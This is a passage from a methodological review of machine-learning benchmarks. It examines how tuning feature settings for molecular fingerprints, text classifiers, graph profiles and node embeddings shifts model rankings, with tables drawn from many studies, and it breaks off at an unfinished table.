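Tuning changed the ranking on all three datasets and the leader on two. On BACE, the lead passed from the RDKit fingerprint at default settings to Ghose-Crippen after tuning, and on HIV it passed from EState to Avalon. Laggner stayed first on BBBP, but its lead over Ghose-Crippen shrank from 4.7 points to 0.5. Averaged over the three datasets, Ghose-Crippen moved from last place (73.7) to first (77.8, against Avalon's 77.7).

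These changes come from tuning every fingerprint. Supporters of one fingerprint could favor it even more by tuning only that one. On BACE, four of the five fingerprints would rank first if a researcher tuned that one and left the others at their defaults. The exception is Laggner, whose tuned score of 80.1 is below the default scores of the other four.

Gains elsewhere may well be smaller. The five fingerprints are those with the largest gains out of a much longer list, so luck probably helped some of them into the top five. BACE has about 1,500 molecules and BBBP about 2,000, which leaves small test sets, and Adamczyk and Ludynia report a single score for each without error bars. They also don't say which part of the data they used to choose the settings. None of the 15 gains is negative. Choosing the settings by test score would produce this result, since the search could always keep the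 default, but so could using a proper validation set if the gains are real. The forest stayed at its defaults throughout, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain would remain if the classifier were tuned too.

ECFP is not in the table, so its average gain was at most about 0.9 points, the gain of the fifth fingerprint listed. ECFP, the baseline that most papers use, seems much less tunable than Ghose-Crippen or the RDKit fingerprint.

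Adamczyk and Ludynia cite two earlier works that tuned fingerprints and, by their account, found that it helped: a 2020 article by Pattanaik and Coley, subtitled "Going Long on Fingerprints", and a 2023 paper by Cui and colleagues on a representation called Hyper-Mol.

### Studies in which tuning changed little

In *Deciphering Molecular Embeddings with Centered Kernel Alignment*, Welsch, Hirte and Kirchmair (2024) varied the radius of circular fingerprints, the family that includes ECFP. They trained random forests on eight datasets about cytochrome P450 enzymes, which break down drugs. Five of the tasks are to predict whether a molecule inhibits an enzyme, and three are to predict whether it is a substrate, meaning that the enzyme acts on it. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, averaged over five random seeds.

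| Task | Radius 1 | Radius 2 (default) | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A2 inhibition | 0.673 | 0.669 | 0.657 | 0.654 |
| 2C19 inhibition | 0.618 | 0.613 | 0.615 | 0.608 |
| 2C9 inhibition | 0.551 | 0.560 | 0.537 | 0.516 |
| 2D6 inhibition | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.485 | 0.459 |
| 3A4 inhibition | 0.562 | 0.557 | 0.557 | 0.558 |
| 2C9 substrate | 0.162 | 0.253 | 0.245 | 0.187 |
| 2D6 substrate | 0.332 | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.230 |
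| 3A4 substrate | 0.258 | 0.236 | 0.278 | 0.251 |

On all five inhibition tasks, the default radius is within 0.005 of the best, so tuning it would gain almost nothing, though a bad choice could lower the score by up to 0.045. On the substrate tasks, no radius is consistently better. Radius 1 beats the default by 0.106 on one of them and loses to it by 0.091 on another. These datasets have fewer than 700 molecules each, compared with more than 12,000 for each inhibition task, so a search could easily pick a radius that happens to suit the validation molecules.

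The table also allows a small test of whether the fingerprint's radius changes rankings, because Welsch and colleagues trained the same forests on physicochemical properties such as molecular weight. On six of the eight tasks, it doesn't change whether the fingerprint or the properties score higher. It does on the other two, which both involve the enzyme 2C9. For inhibition, the properties score 0.557, and the fingerprint scores higher only at radius 2, by less than the variation between seeds. For substrates, the properties score 0.202, which is higher than the fingerprint's score at radius 1 and 4 but lower than its score at radius 2 and 3. The default radius of 2 was already the fingerprint's best on both tasks.

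To find out why the radius matters so little, Welsch and colleagues measured how similarly two forests group the same molecules. Forests trained with different radii grouped them in much the same way, but forests trained on physicochemical properties grouped them differently. Welsch and colleagues conclude that the learned decision rules hardly change with the radius. This makes sense because a larger radius only adds columns, and the forest can still use the old ones. They also cite two earlier studies that found little benefit, one on the radius in similarity searches and one on tuning fingerprints for random forests.

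Adamczyk and colleagues report a similar result for peptides, short chains of amino acids. They combined three fingerprints with LightGBM, a gradient boosting program, and tested them on 132 datasets from six benchmarks. Tuning the fingerprints brought no significant gain on five of the benchmarks, so they used the default radius and path lengths on those five. Two of the researchers had found large gains from tuning a year earlier, so the result can't be explained by a lack of interest in tuning.

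The exception was PeptideReactor, a benchmark of 50 datasets for comparing ways of encoding peptides. Its organisers fix the classifier, a random forest of 100 trees, and encourage participants to tune the features, which reverses the usual practice. Adamczyk and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to search ECFP radii from 2 to 4 and similar ranges for the other two fingerprints. Some of the datasets contain whole proteins, for which larger substructures might help. Tuned ECFP reached an average F1 score of 81.7% and came fourth overall. When the search could also choose among the three fingerprints for each dataset, the score rose to 82.9% and ranked first, ahead of the best sequence encoding at 82.4%. But each sequence encoding was scored separately, and choosing the best of several for each dataset would probably have raised their score too.

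Computing time is a weak reason to leave fingerprints untuned. On one of the larger peptide datasets, computing ECFP and training the classifier took 19 seconds on a desktop processor, while one of the neural networks took up to 60 hours on a data-centre graphics card.

### Counts and collisions

The peptide study found little to gain from tuning, but it had already made the important choice of using counts instead of bits on every dataset. It also tested bits on Peptides-func, a dataset from a benchmark designed to show that graph networks need to connect distant parts of a molecule. The metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards ranking the rare positives near the top. The last two columns show how many of the 14 other models in the comparison score higher than the fingerprint.

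| Fingerprint | Score with bits | Score with counts | Models ahead of bits | Models ahead of counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECFP | 70.57 | 74.60 | 5 | 0 |
| Topological Torsion | 66.18 | 73.18 | 10 | 0 |
| RDKit | 63.88 | 73.11 | 13 | 0 |

This is the clearest case of a feature setting determining a ranking. All three fingerprints match or beat every other model when they use counts, but the RDKit fingerprint beats only one when it uses bits. On the companion dataset, Peptides-struct, switching from counts to bits raises ECFP's average error from 0.243 to 0.305 and moves it from first place to last, while the graph models all lie between 0.245 and 0.255. A researcher who had used bits and tuned only the classifier might have concluded that the task needs a network with a long range, the opposite of what Adamczyk and colleagues concluded.

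Counts help partly because they reflect a peptide's size, but size isn't the whole explanation, since adding sequence length to the bits lowered ECFP's score on Peptides-func to 68.46. Peptides consist of repeated building blocks, so the number of repetitions probably matters more for them than for typical drug molecules. All the earlier fingerprint-based peptide models that Adamczyk and colleagues reviewed had used bits, although counts require no more computation.

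So the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The largest average gain in the 2024 experiment, 4.0 points for Ghose-Crippen, also came from using counts. Researchers who found little benefit had varied the radius or had already settled on counts. "Tuning the fingerprint" can mean changing the radius or switching to counts, and the results differ a great deal.

Collisions have a smaller effect. In *Hash Collisions in Molecular Fingerprints*, Virany and Tripp (2025) compared hashed ECFPs with exact ones, which give every piece its own column. They used Gaussian processes, models that predict a molecule's value from those of similar molecules. The similarity between two count vectors x and y is

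T(x, y) = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ max(xᵢ, yᵢ).

When two different pieces share a column, called a collision, the molecules seem to share a piece that they don't, which makes their similarity T too high. A random pair of molecules had 1.4 collisions on average with 2,048 columns, which raised T by 0.008, and 4.9 with 512 columns, which raised it by 0.031.

The task was to predict how strongly a docking program expects a molecule to bind to each of five proteins. Virany and Tripp trained on 10,000 molecules, tested on about 38,000 and averaged ten runs. The scores are R², the share of the variation that the model explains. The last column shows Sort & Slice, a method that gives each of the most common pieces in a reference collection its own position in the fingerprint and drops the rest.

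| Protein | Hashed, 2,048 | Hashed, 4,096 | Exact | Sort & Slice, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESR2 | 0.532 | 0.540 | 0.553 | 0.541 |
| F2 | 0.838 | 0.842 | 0.848 | 0.843 |
| KIT | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.745 | 0.716 |
| PARP1 | 0.872 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| PGR | 0.449 | 0.457 | 0.470 | 0.480 |

Exact fingerprints gained 0.006 to 0.017 over the best hashed version, which always had 4,096 columns, and 0.010 to 0.030 over the usual 2,048-column version. These gains were consistent and statistically significant, but small. Sort & Slice with only 512 columns did at least slightly better than hashing with 2,048 on all five proteins, although Virany and Tripp warn that its scores may be too high because the training and test molecules came from its reference collection. None of these improvements helped when Virany and Tripp used the models to search for strongly binding molecules one at a time,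 and exact fingerprints found them no faster than hashed ones.

Such small differences can still decide a close comparison. In *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints*, Money-Kyrle, Dablander and colleagues (2026) trained a graph network to predict a molecule's hashed ECFP and used the network's output as features for LightGBM. They compared these features with two versions of ECFP, one hashed and one with Sort & Slice, on the same train-test splits. On two MoleculeNet tasks, predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fats and how much energy they release in water, the network's features beat the hashed fingerprint but lost to Sort & Slice. If the comparison had included only the usual hashed baseline, the network would have ranked first on both tasks.

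### The 28-model benchmark

*Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning* (Praski, Adamczyk and Czech, 2025; revised November 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind. It covers four fingerprints and 24 neural networks pretrained on large collections of molecules, using 25 classification datasets. Praski and colleagues froze the networks' weights, used their output as features, and trained random forest, logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers on every representation.

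Of the 24 networks, only CheMeleon outperformed ECFP, with a mean AUROC of 81.17% against 79.95%. CheMeleon is a graph network pretrained to predict many standard chemical properties. The first version of the study, in 2025, didn't include it, and the winner was CLAMP, with 82.55%. Praski and colleagues later retrained CLAMP to remove a data leak, and it no longer outperforms ECFP. This correction changed the top of the ranking more than most of the tuning experiments above did.

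Praski and colleagues tuned only the classifiers in this benchmark. The search grids in the first version cover five values of a random forest setting, ten regularization strengths for logistic regression and five neighbour counts for k-nearest neighbours, and they are the same for every representation. The benchmark uses the count version of ECFP. Praski and colleagues do not state its radius or length, so these are probably the library's defaults, radius 2 and 2,048 columns.

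Tuning the fingerprint would probably not be enough to close the 1.22-point gap to CheMeleon. ECFP gained at most about 0.9 points in Adamczyk and Ludynia's experiment, and that search could choose counts, which the benchmark already uses. In the first version of the benchmark, ECFP averaged 79.89% with counts and 78.94% with bits, so most of the benefit may already be in the baseline's score. Tuning could still change the radius, which made little difference on the large cytochrome datasets, and reduce collisions, whose effect has been measured only in regression. But the 0.9-point figure comes from only three datasets and a forest with default settings, so a larger gain is possible on the benchmark's 25 datasets.

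A gain of less than 1.22 points for ECFP would be enough to change the verdict, though. Praski and colleagues rank the models by counting wins on individual datasets and treat a difference of less than one point as a tie, so a half-point gain for ECFP could turn some of CheMeleon's narrow wins into ties. CheMeleon has a 64% chance of beating ECFP on a new dataset, according to the average estimate from their statistical model, and they describe it as at least as good as ECFP but not definitely better.

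The fingerprint beat or matched the other 23 networks with its settings largely untuned, so tuning the fingerprint further would probably widen its lead and strengthen the conclusion. However, the networks were also at a disadvantage, because their weights were frozen and couldn't adapt to the task. The result applies to ready-made features and doesn't show how the networks would perform after further training on each dataset.

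The choice of classifier affects the rankings, even with identical grids. In the first version, R-MAT, a network that applies the attention mechanism of language models to molecules, led ECFP by 0.5 points with random forests, 2.7 with logistic regression and 4.9 with nearest neighbours. Among more than 50 model variants, ECFP had the fourth-best average rank with random forests, the twelfth with logistic regression and the twenty-third with nearest neighbours, so a benchmark that used only nearest neighbours would have made it look mediocre.

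Praski and colleagues dealt with this by reporting the best of the three classifiers for each representation and dataset. This is fairer to ECFP than forcing it to use nearest neighbours, but it helps some representations more than others. Compared with using the best single classifier throughout, it raised R-MAT's average by 0.9 points and ECFP's by only 0.4. A representation that does about equally well with several classifiers can gain more from picking the best each time, partly because it has more chances of scoring well by luck.

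Money-Kyrle and colleagues found that changing the downstream model can reverse the ranking. Their network clearly lost to Sort & Slice fingerprints on four regression tasks with LightGBM. When they replaced LightGBM with kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similarities between molecules, the network won three of the four and tied the other. They suggest that decision trees struggle with learned features because a tree splits on one column at a time, while the useful information in a network's output may be spread across many columns. Each fingerprint column stands for one or a few particular pieces of a molecule, which suits trees better.

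The neural networks had one more advantage. Many came in several variants, with different sizes or training methods, and Praski and colleagues kept the best variant of each, judged on the same 25 datasets that they used for the final ranking. The 28 models had 53 variants between them. For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose that chance shifts the score on each dataset independently, with a standard deviation of two points. The average over 25 datasets then has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the best of six equally good variants would gain about 1.27 times that, or 0.5 points, by luck. GraphMVP, one of the graph networks, had six variants in the first version. Most models had fewer, and chance tends to shift the scores of variants tested on the same molecules in the same direction, so the usual advantage is probably smaller. Because this advantage favours the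 networks, it can't explain why nearly all of them failed to beat ECFP.

Chance could partly explain CheMeleon's success. It was the best of 24 networks, and one would have come first even if all 24 were equally good. Each dataset also had only one train-test split, so some of CheMeleon's wins may be due to how the molecules happened to be divided. Praski and colleagues therefore compared CheMeleon and ECFP again on 11 other datasets, using five-fold cross-validation that kept molecules with the same core structure together. Neither had a clear advantage, and they recommend trying both.

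## Experiments on text features and graph features

With molecular fingerprints, the gain from tuning depended mostly on which setting researchers varied. Similarly, in experiments on text and graphs, a few choices about what goes into the feature vector account for much of the gain, and sometimes a single better default provides most of it.

### Thirty trials for a word-count baseline

The support vector machine that came last on the Stanford sentiment treebank may just have had poor settings. Yogatama and Smith searched properly for good settings for logistic regression, a similar linear classifier, on this dataset and seven other text classification tasks.

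Each search had 30 trials. In a trial, the program builds the features, trains the classifier and scores it on the development set. It then divides the configurations tried so far into a better and a worse group, and estimates how common each setting is in each group. The next configuration x is one with a high ratio

p(x | better group) / p(x | worse group).

If binary weighting appears in most of the better trials and few of the worse ones, the program tends to try it again, but it still gives some probability to options it has rarely tried. The program varies the features and the classifier settings together.

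The table compares the tuned classifier's test accuracy with results that Yogatama and Smith copied from earlier papers.

| Task | Best earlier support vector machine or logistic regression | Tuned logistic regression | Best published rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford sentiment | 79.4 | 82.4 | 87.8 (paragraph vector) |
| Amazon electronics reviews | 90.70 | 91.56 | 92.22 (convolutional network) |
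| IMDB film reviews | 90.60 | 90.85 | 91.26 (convolutional network) |
| 20 Newsgroups, all topics | 82.80 | 87.84 | 84.00 (learned vectors for features and labels) |

On the sentiment treebank, the linear baseline rises from last place to a tie with the plain recursive neural network, but it stays more than five points behind the leader. On the Amazon reviews, the best earlier support vector machine had lost to an ordinary neural network, which scored 91.24%. The tuned baseline beats that network and falls 0.02 points short of the second-best convolutional network, a difference of five reviews out of 25,000. It takes first place on 20 Newsgroups. It also takes first place in predicting votes from speeches in the US Congress, with 78.59% against 77.67%, a margin of only about four of the 411 test documents.

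Better features can't explain all of the improvement, because the search also tuned regularization. It chose a C of at least 10 on all eight tasks and above 100 on four of them, compared with scikit-learn's default of 1. The earlier results for support vector machines give a rough idea of how much the features contributed. On the Amazon reviews, adding word pairs to single words raised the support vector machine's score from 88.62% to 90.70%, closing about 70% of the gap to the tuned logistic regression. On IMDB, the same change closed a little over half of the gap. The rest could come from the weighting, the regularization or the change of classifier, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

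On 20 Newsgroups, two logistic regressions with different settings differ by about five points of accuracy. The earlier one used all n-grams up to length five, a hand-designed normalization and a mixed L1 and L2 penalty. The one found by the search used single words and pairs, binary weighting and a plain L2 penalty. The earlier baseline did worse even though it had more features and its designers had put some effort into it.

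Yogatama and Smith conclude that every task has its own best choices, and they doubt that an expert would have picked these ones without trial and error, but the chosen settings are similar across tasks. The search chose binary weighting on seven of the eight tasks and kept stop words on six. It never chose plain counts. Three tasks got the same representation: single words and pairs, binary weighting, and stop words kept. Using those three settings as a default might have given much of the benefit without any search over features, although nobody ran that comparison. On the Amazon reviews, the earlier researchers had tested different weightings and chosen the logarithm of the count. They had not considered binary weighting, so more trials in their search space would not have found it.

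The competing models' scores come from their original papers, with whatever tuning they had there, so the comparison favours logistic regression to an unknown extent. By the reasoning of Dodge and colleagues, this makes logistic regression's losses more informative than its wins. The convolutional networks still scored higher on both sets of reviews after logistic regression got 30 tuning trials, so their lead there doesn't depend on an under-tuned baseline. Logistic regression's win on 20 Newsgroups shows that the published baseline was too weak, but a competing model might have beaten it if given 30 new trials.

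### Settings that the older method did not have

Levy, Goldberg and Dagan found a related problem with word vectors in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015). A word vector is a list of numbers representing a word, built so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Older methods count how often each pair of words occurs close together. Newer ones, such as word2vec, train a small model to predict a word's neighbours. By 2015, many researchers believed prediction worked much better than counting.

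The newer programs also had several settings that the older methods lacked. One of them raises the frequency of each context word to the power 0.75, which reduces the influence of rare context words. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan added such settings to the counting methods and tuned all the methods. Much of the gap disappeared, and no method was best throughout. Researchers had credited the newer algorithm with an advantage that came largely from the settings bundled with it. A larger search over the counting methods' usual settings would not have revealed this, because it would not have included the useful options.

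### A graph baseline with a poor default

In graph classification, each example is a whole graph, such as a molecule or a small social network. The Local Degree Profile, which Cai and Wang proposed in 2018, is a simple way to turn such a graph into features using only the degree of each node, or its number of links. For each node, it records the node's own degree and the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of its neighbours' degrees.

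In a star with one central node and four outer ones, the centre has degree 4 and its neighbours all have degree 1, so its profile is (4, 1, 1, 1, 0). Each outer node has the profile (1, 4, 4, 4, 0). The method then makes a histogram of each of the five numbers over all the nodes and joins the histograms. With 50 bins per histogram, every graph becomes a vector of 250 numbers, whatever its size.

The method has four settings: the number of bins, the choice between a histogram and a cumulative distribution, an optional log scale, and normalization. Normalization can divide the degrees by the highest degree in each graph, divide them by the highest degree in the whole dataset, or leave them unchanged.

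Adamczyk and Czech (2023), in *Strengthening structural baselines for graph classification using Local Topological Profile*, tested these settings with a random forest of 500 trees on nine datasets. They started from defaults based on Cai and Wang's paper, including normalization per graph, and varied one setting at a time. They conclude that tuning the feature settings is "not necessary", but normalization makes a large difference in their own results, as shown by the first two columns of scores below, which differ only in that setting. The next column adds further features to the profile, and the last gives the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), a strong graph neural network, measured under the fair-comparison protocol of Errica and colleagues. The scores are mean test accuracies in percent.

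| Dataset | Profile, normalized per graph | Profile, not normalized | Profile with added features | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 74.9 | 76.0 | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| NCI1 | 73.8 | 77.2 | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| PROTEINS | 71.1 | 70.6 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| ENZYMES | 36.8 | 37.4 | 42.5 | 59.6 |
| IMDB-B | 65.9 | 71.3 | 74.5 | 71.2 |
| IMDB-M | 43.9 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 48.5 |
| REDDIT-B | 89.6 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 89.9 |
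| REDDIT-5K | 52.8 | 51.9 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
| COLLAB | 73.5 | 75.7 | 79.4 | 75.6 |

The profile loses to GIN on all nine datasets when normalized per graph, but beats it on four without normalization. Adamczyk and Czech rank eight methods on each dataset, and the unnormalized profile comes fourth overall with an average rank of 4.0. Using the normalized scores instead gives an average rank of 6.0, which would be seventh. A researcher who had tuned only the forest would have missed this improvement, since tuning the forest had no significant effect in Adamczyk and Czech's preliminary tests.

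This is probably because dividing by the highest degree throws away information. Every node in a triangle has degree 2, and every node in a group of ten that all link to each other has degree 9. After normalization per graph, every node in both has degree 1. IMDB-B and IMDB-M consist of small, dense networks of film actors, where the absolute number of links may be informative. Cai and Wang had found normalization more useful, but with support vector machines. Adamczyk and Czech suggest that a random forest doesn't need it because it splits the data on one feature at a time. Normalization may therefore have been a reasonable default for support vector machines.

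The conclusion that tuning isn't needed can still hold, because it concerns tuning for each dataset separately. With unnormalized degrees, accuracy averaged only 0.23 points below the best option for each dataset, compared with 2.03 points below for normalization per graph. The other settings mattered less. Using fifty bins came within 0.22 points of the best number of bins, and the histogram and the cumulative distribution performed almost equally well. One better default therefore achieves nearly all the gain these tests could detect, just as better defaults removed much of the tunability that Probst and colleagues measured in classifiers. But somebody still has to find that default, and a benchmark that used the old one would have underrated the method.

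Adamczyk and Czech don't describe any separate data for choosing the new default, and they counted wins on the same nine datasets they used for the final comparison, so they probably chose it on the test folds. This is unlikely to explain a gain of five points on both IMDB datasets, because they chose among three options and applied the choice to all nine datasets. But it could easily explain the 0.1-point leads over GIN on IMDB-B and COLLAB, which are small next to a standard deviation of two to four points between folds.

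They also varied the number of bins and the scale while still normalizing the degrees per graph. A different number of bins might work better with unnormalized degrees, and their test would have missed it. They do not report a joint search for the forest. For a timing comparison with the original support vector machine, they tuned features and classifier separately, because a joint grid would have needed about 20 times as many models.

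Adding features raised accuracy by 2.1 points on average, about as much as the 1.8 points gained by dropping the default normalization. The extended method, the Local Topological Profile, adds three measures for every link in the graph. Edge betweenness is the share of the graph's shortest paths that run through the link. The Jaccard index divides the number of neighbours the link's two ends share by the number that either has. The local degree score is high when the link leads to a node that is well connected compared with its surroundings.

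With the added features, the baseline's average rank improved from 4.0 to 2.6, just ahead of GIN at 2.7. Over nine datasets, that lead amounts to one place on one dataset. The baseline clearly outperforms GIN on the social networks IMDB-B and COLLAB but trails it by 17 points on ENZYMES, where the nodes carry features the baseline doesn't use. Another baseline, which uses only those node features and not the links, beats both methods on ENZYMES with 65.2%.

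### Node embeddings and the settings around them

In other graph benchmarks, the examples are the nodes of one large network, and the task is to predict a label for each node or to find missing links. A node embedding represents each node as a vector. One popular method, node2vec, takes random walks through the network, treats each walk as a sentence, and trains word vectors on these sentences. Its settings include the number and length of the walks and the size of the vectors.

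Mara, Lijffijt and de Bie (2020), in *Benchmarking Network Embedding Models for Link Prediction*, compared 17 embedding methods on seven networks. They hid 20% of the links, trained on the rest, and measured how well each method distinguished hidden links from unconnected pairs of nodes. They ran the experiment once with tuned embedding settings and once with the recommended defaults. Tuning improved AUROC only slightly in most cases, but by up to 5% in the 8% of network-method pairs where the improvement was significant. A 5% gain is large for this benchmark, in which 16 of 29 entries have average AUROCs between 0.923 and 0.963. Methods based on deep or probabilistic models gained more than node2vec, which hardly improved.

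The "default" runs were partly tuned. Mara and colleagues tuned the regularization of the logistic regression that predicted the links, and chose among four operators for combining two nodes' vectors into one. If the vectors are (1, 2) and (3, −2), averaging them gives (2, 0), multiplying them gives (3, −4), taking absolute differences gives (2, 4), and squaring the differences gives (4, 16). The experiment therefore measures the loss from leaving the embedding's own settings at default while tuning everything after it, which is close to what Weerts and colleagues call tuning risk.

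The operator mattered far more than most of the embedding settings. The best operator beat the worst by 0.144 AUROC on average, with a standard deviation of 0.091. Because this gap is measured from the worst operator, it overstates what a researcher would lose by following a sensible convention. Multiplication was most often the best operator and would probably have been close to the best in many cases. But some methods did better with other operators, and Mara and colleagues note that some papers don't report which one they used.

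The choice of software also changed the ranking. For LINE, a method that learns from direct links and shared neighbours, the original program scored 0.963 on one network, while a reimplementation in a popular library scored 0.850. Among the 29 entries, the original ranked 12.6 on average and the reimplementation 19.3. Mara and colleagues blame such gaps on numerical instability, approximations, and software versions with different defaults. Researchers could tune LINE's listed settings and still underrate it by using the weaker program.

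A baseline with no settings of its own to tune tied with the best embedding for first place, with an average AUROC of 0.963. Mara and colleagues built it by feeding logistic regression five simple scores for each pair of nodes, such as the number of shared neighbours and the product of the two degrees. On a network of students and courses, four of the five scores did worse than chance on their own, with an AUROC of 0.370, because students never link directly to other students. Combined, the five scores reached 0.966 on that network. Earlier comparisons that used only one such score as the baseline could have made the embeddings look much more useful than they are.

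### When tuning only the classifier is enough

A baseline can score poorly because its classifier, rather than its feature stage, was left untuned. *Network Representation Learning* (Gurukar, Vijayan and colleagues, 2019) reports such a case for Laplacian Eigenmaps, an older method that gives linked nodes similar vectors. The test used BlogCatalog, a network of about 10,000 bloggers with 39 interest groups. With default logistic regression settings, the method had a macro-F1 score (the F1 score averaged over the groups) of 3.9%, similar to what earlier papers had reported for it. Tuning only the logistic regression raised the score to 29.2%.

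This is by far the largest gain from a classifier setting in any of these experiments, and the small values of the features may explain it. In Gurukar and colleagues' formula, the squared entries in each column of the embedding, weighted by the nodes' degrees, add up to 1. The degrees in BlogCatalog add up to about 668,000, so a typical entry is around 0.001. A classifier can use such small numbers only by giving them very large weights, which the default penalty strongly discourages. If this explanation is right, rescaling the columns might have helped as much as tuning C, and the problem lay in combining these features with the classifier's default penalty.

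The difference matters for rankings. Two earlier papers had reported macro-F1 scores of 21.1% and 27.3% for DeepWalk, a rival method based on random walks, on the same data with the same proportion of training nodes. Laplacian Eigenmaps scores far below both with the default classifier settings, but above both with a tuned classifier. This shows that using one fixed classifier for every embedding can be very unfair to embeddings on an unusual scale. It doesn't prove that Laplacian Eigenmaps, the older method, is better, because DeepWalk's score might also rise with a tuned classifier. Gurukar and colleagues observe that most papers in the field don't tune the logistic regression.

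Two careful benchmarks can rank a method differently even after tuning it. Gurukar and colleagues found that M-NMF, an embedding method that takes account of communities in the network, was the best of 12 methods at predicting links. In the benchmark by Mara and colleagues, its average rank is only 13.4 among the 29 entries. Both groups tuned M-NMF, but they searched different settings. Gurukar and colleagues tried three values for each of two weights that balance the parts of its training objective, while Mara and colleagues varied the number of communities. The benchmarks also use different networks, competing methods and ways of sampling unconnected pairs, so the search space may be only part of the reason.

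### Do the embedding settings interact?

*node2vec: Scalable Feature Learning for Networks* tests two settings, p and q, which steer the random walks. After a step from node A to node B, the walk returns to A with relative weight 1/p, moves to a neighbor of both A and B with weight 1, and moves further from A with weight 1/q. A high p discourages going back, and a low q encourages exploring. On BlogCatalog, with all other settings at their defaults, low values of both worked best.

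Martin and Riebeling (2020), in *A Process for the Evaluation of Node Embedding Methods*, searched all of node2vec's settings jointly with the classifier's. They trained the embedding on the whole network, without labels, then used half of the nodes to train the classifier, a quarter to choose the configuration and a quarter for the final test. On BlogCatalog, the best configuration with either classifier had p = 2, the opposite of the earlier advice, and more and longer walks. The best q was 0.25 with a random forest and 1 with logistic regression.

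Martin and Riebeling take this as a sign of strong interaction between the settings. If they are right, changing p and q alone gives the wrong answer, much as testing features under a badly regularized classifier can. But the evidence is thin, because it consists of only the best configuration from each random search. They found that many different configurations scored about the same, so the winning value of p may be mostly luck. The node2vec scores listed with these settings are also lower than those in the paper's main results, at 0.22 against 0.354 on BlogCatalog with logistic regression. A direct test would vary p under both sets of walk settings and repeat each run several times.

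They recommend against using the default settings but add that a long search usually isn't necessary. Both can be true if the default lies outside a large region of good configurations, since a few random trials would then probably land inside it. The choice of classifier had a clearer effect on their ranking. With logistic regression on BlogCatalog, node2vec had a micro-F1 of 0.354, against 0.342 for GraRep, a method that factorizes matrices of multi-step connections. With a random forest, GraRep led by 0.244 to 0.088.

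Vector length is the one setting that all these embedding methods share, and benchmarks often fix it at 128. In *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026) varied it from 4 to 4,096 for five methods on seven networks, training nearly every combination 30 times. Accuracy usually rose steeply at first as the length increased. For node2vec and two other methods, it then mostly levelled off and stayed about the same over a wide range of lengths. For GraphSAGE (a graph neural network) and VERSE (which preserves similarities between nodes), it often peaked and then fell.

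Comparing all methods at the same embedding length can therefore favor some of them. Very long embeddings would give node2vec an advantage over VERSE that has little to do with how well each performs at its best length. The task also matters, because VERSE often did best at link prediction with quite short embeddings. Schumacher and colleagues tuned the classifier separately for each length, so poor regularization probably doesn't explain the decline. They tuned the embeddings' other settings only at length 128 and reused them for the other lengths, which could put very short and very long embeddings at a disadvantage. When they retuned at every length on one dataset, the general trends stayed much the same.

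### Tuning without labels

All these searches need labels to score each configuration. Researchers often promote node embeddings for data without labels, but then choose the settings by accuracy on a labelled benchmark. A user without labels can't repeat that step and may get much worse results than the published ones. On Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers in seven subject areas, the accuracy of one such method, CCA-SSG, ranged from 30% to 73% depending on its settings.

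Jeong and Donnat (2025), in *LOBSTUR*, propose choosing the configuration whose embeddings change least between similar versions of the network. They first generate artificial copies. Each node in a copy takes its features from itself or from one of its k most similar nodes, and its links follow those of the similar nodes. In the underlying model, the probability of a link between nodes i and j is

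p(i, j) = (number of i's k most similar nodes that link to j) / k.

With k = 20, if five of the 20 nodes most similar to i link to j, the copy links i to j with probability 0.25.

For each configuration, they train the embedding method on two copies and apply both trained models to a third. They then look for the linear transformations that bring the two resulting embeddings closest together, since these may differ in rotation and scale, and measure the remaining distance. They repeat this with 20 pairs of models and choose the configuration with the smallest average distance. They exclude embeddings that use too few dimensions beforehand, because an embedding that put all the nodes on one line could be perfectly consistent but useless.

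Jeong and Donnat's headline result is a 65.9% improvement in classification accuracy, from an average of 0.41 to 0.68 over six datasets. On Cora, accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.65. The lower figures are for one method, BGRL, at its default settings, and the higher ones are for configurations that the procedure chose from four methods, so tuning alone did not produce these gains. The table gives the accuracy Jeong and Donnat report for each method at its default settings and after label-free tuning.

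| Dataset | BGRL | CCA-SSG | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.35 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.68 |
| Citeseer | 0.32 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.53 → 0.55 |
| PubMed | 0.62 → 0.68 | 0.49 → 0.81 | failed → 0.78 |
| Coauthor CS | 0.47 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.79 | failed → 0.72 |

On Cora, switching from BGRL to GRACE without any tuning would have gained almost as much as the whole procedure. But tuning changes the rankings. On PubMed, CCA-SSG trails BGRL by 13 points at the defaults and leads it by 13 after tuning. On Cora, tuning shrinks GRACE's lead over CCA-SSG from 29 points to 3. A benchmark that ran all three methods at their defaults would have greatly understated CCA-SSG's performance. Where training with GRACE's defaults was too unstable to give a result, the benchmark would have had no score for GRACE.

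These gains are probably larger than most users would see. Jeong and Donnat limited every embedding to eight dimensions, and Schumacher and colleagues found that accuracy generally improves a lot when very short vectors are made longer. Default settings that suit longer vectors may work badly with only eight dimensions.

The label-free search also takes a lot of compute. For CCA-SSG, it covers 112 configurations with 40 trained models each, or 4,480 training runs for one method on one dataset. Simpler criteria did about as well. Choosing among all four methods by stable rank, a measure of how many dimensions an embedding effectively uses, also gave an average accuracy of 0.68 over the six datasets, and it needs no artificial copies of the network. Within BGRL alone, stable rank did better, averaging 0.62 against 0.55 on the four datasets tested.

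## Experiments that vary both the features and the classifier

Most of the experiments on molecules, text and graphs either changed one stage of the pipeline and held the other fixed, or searched both at once and reported only the best result. Neither design can show which stage a gain came from. To find out, a researcher has to run every method four times:

| | Default classifier | Tuned classifier |
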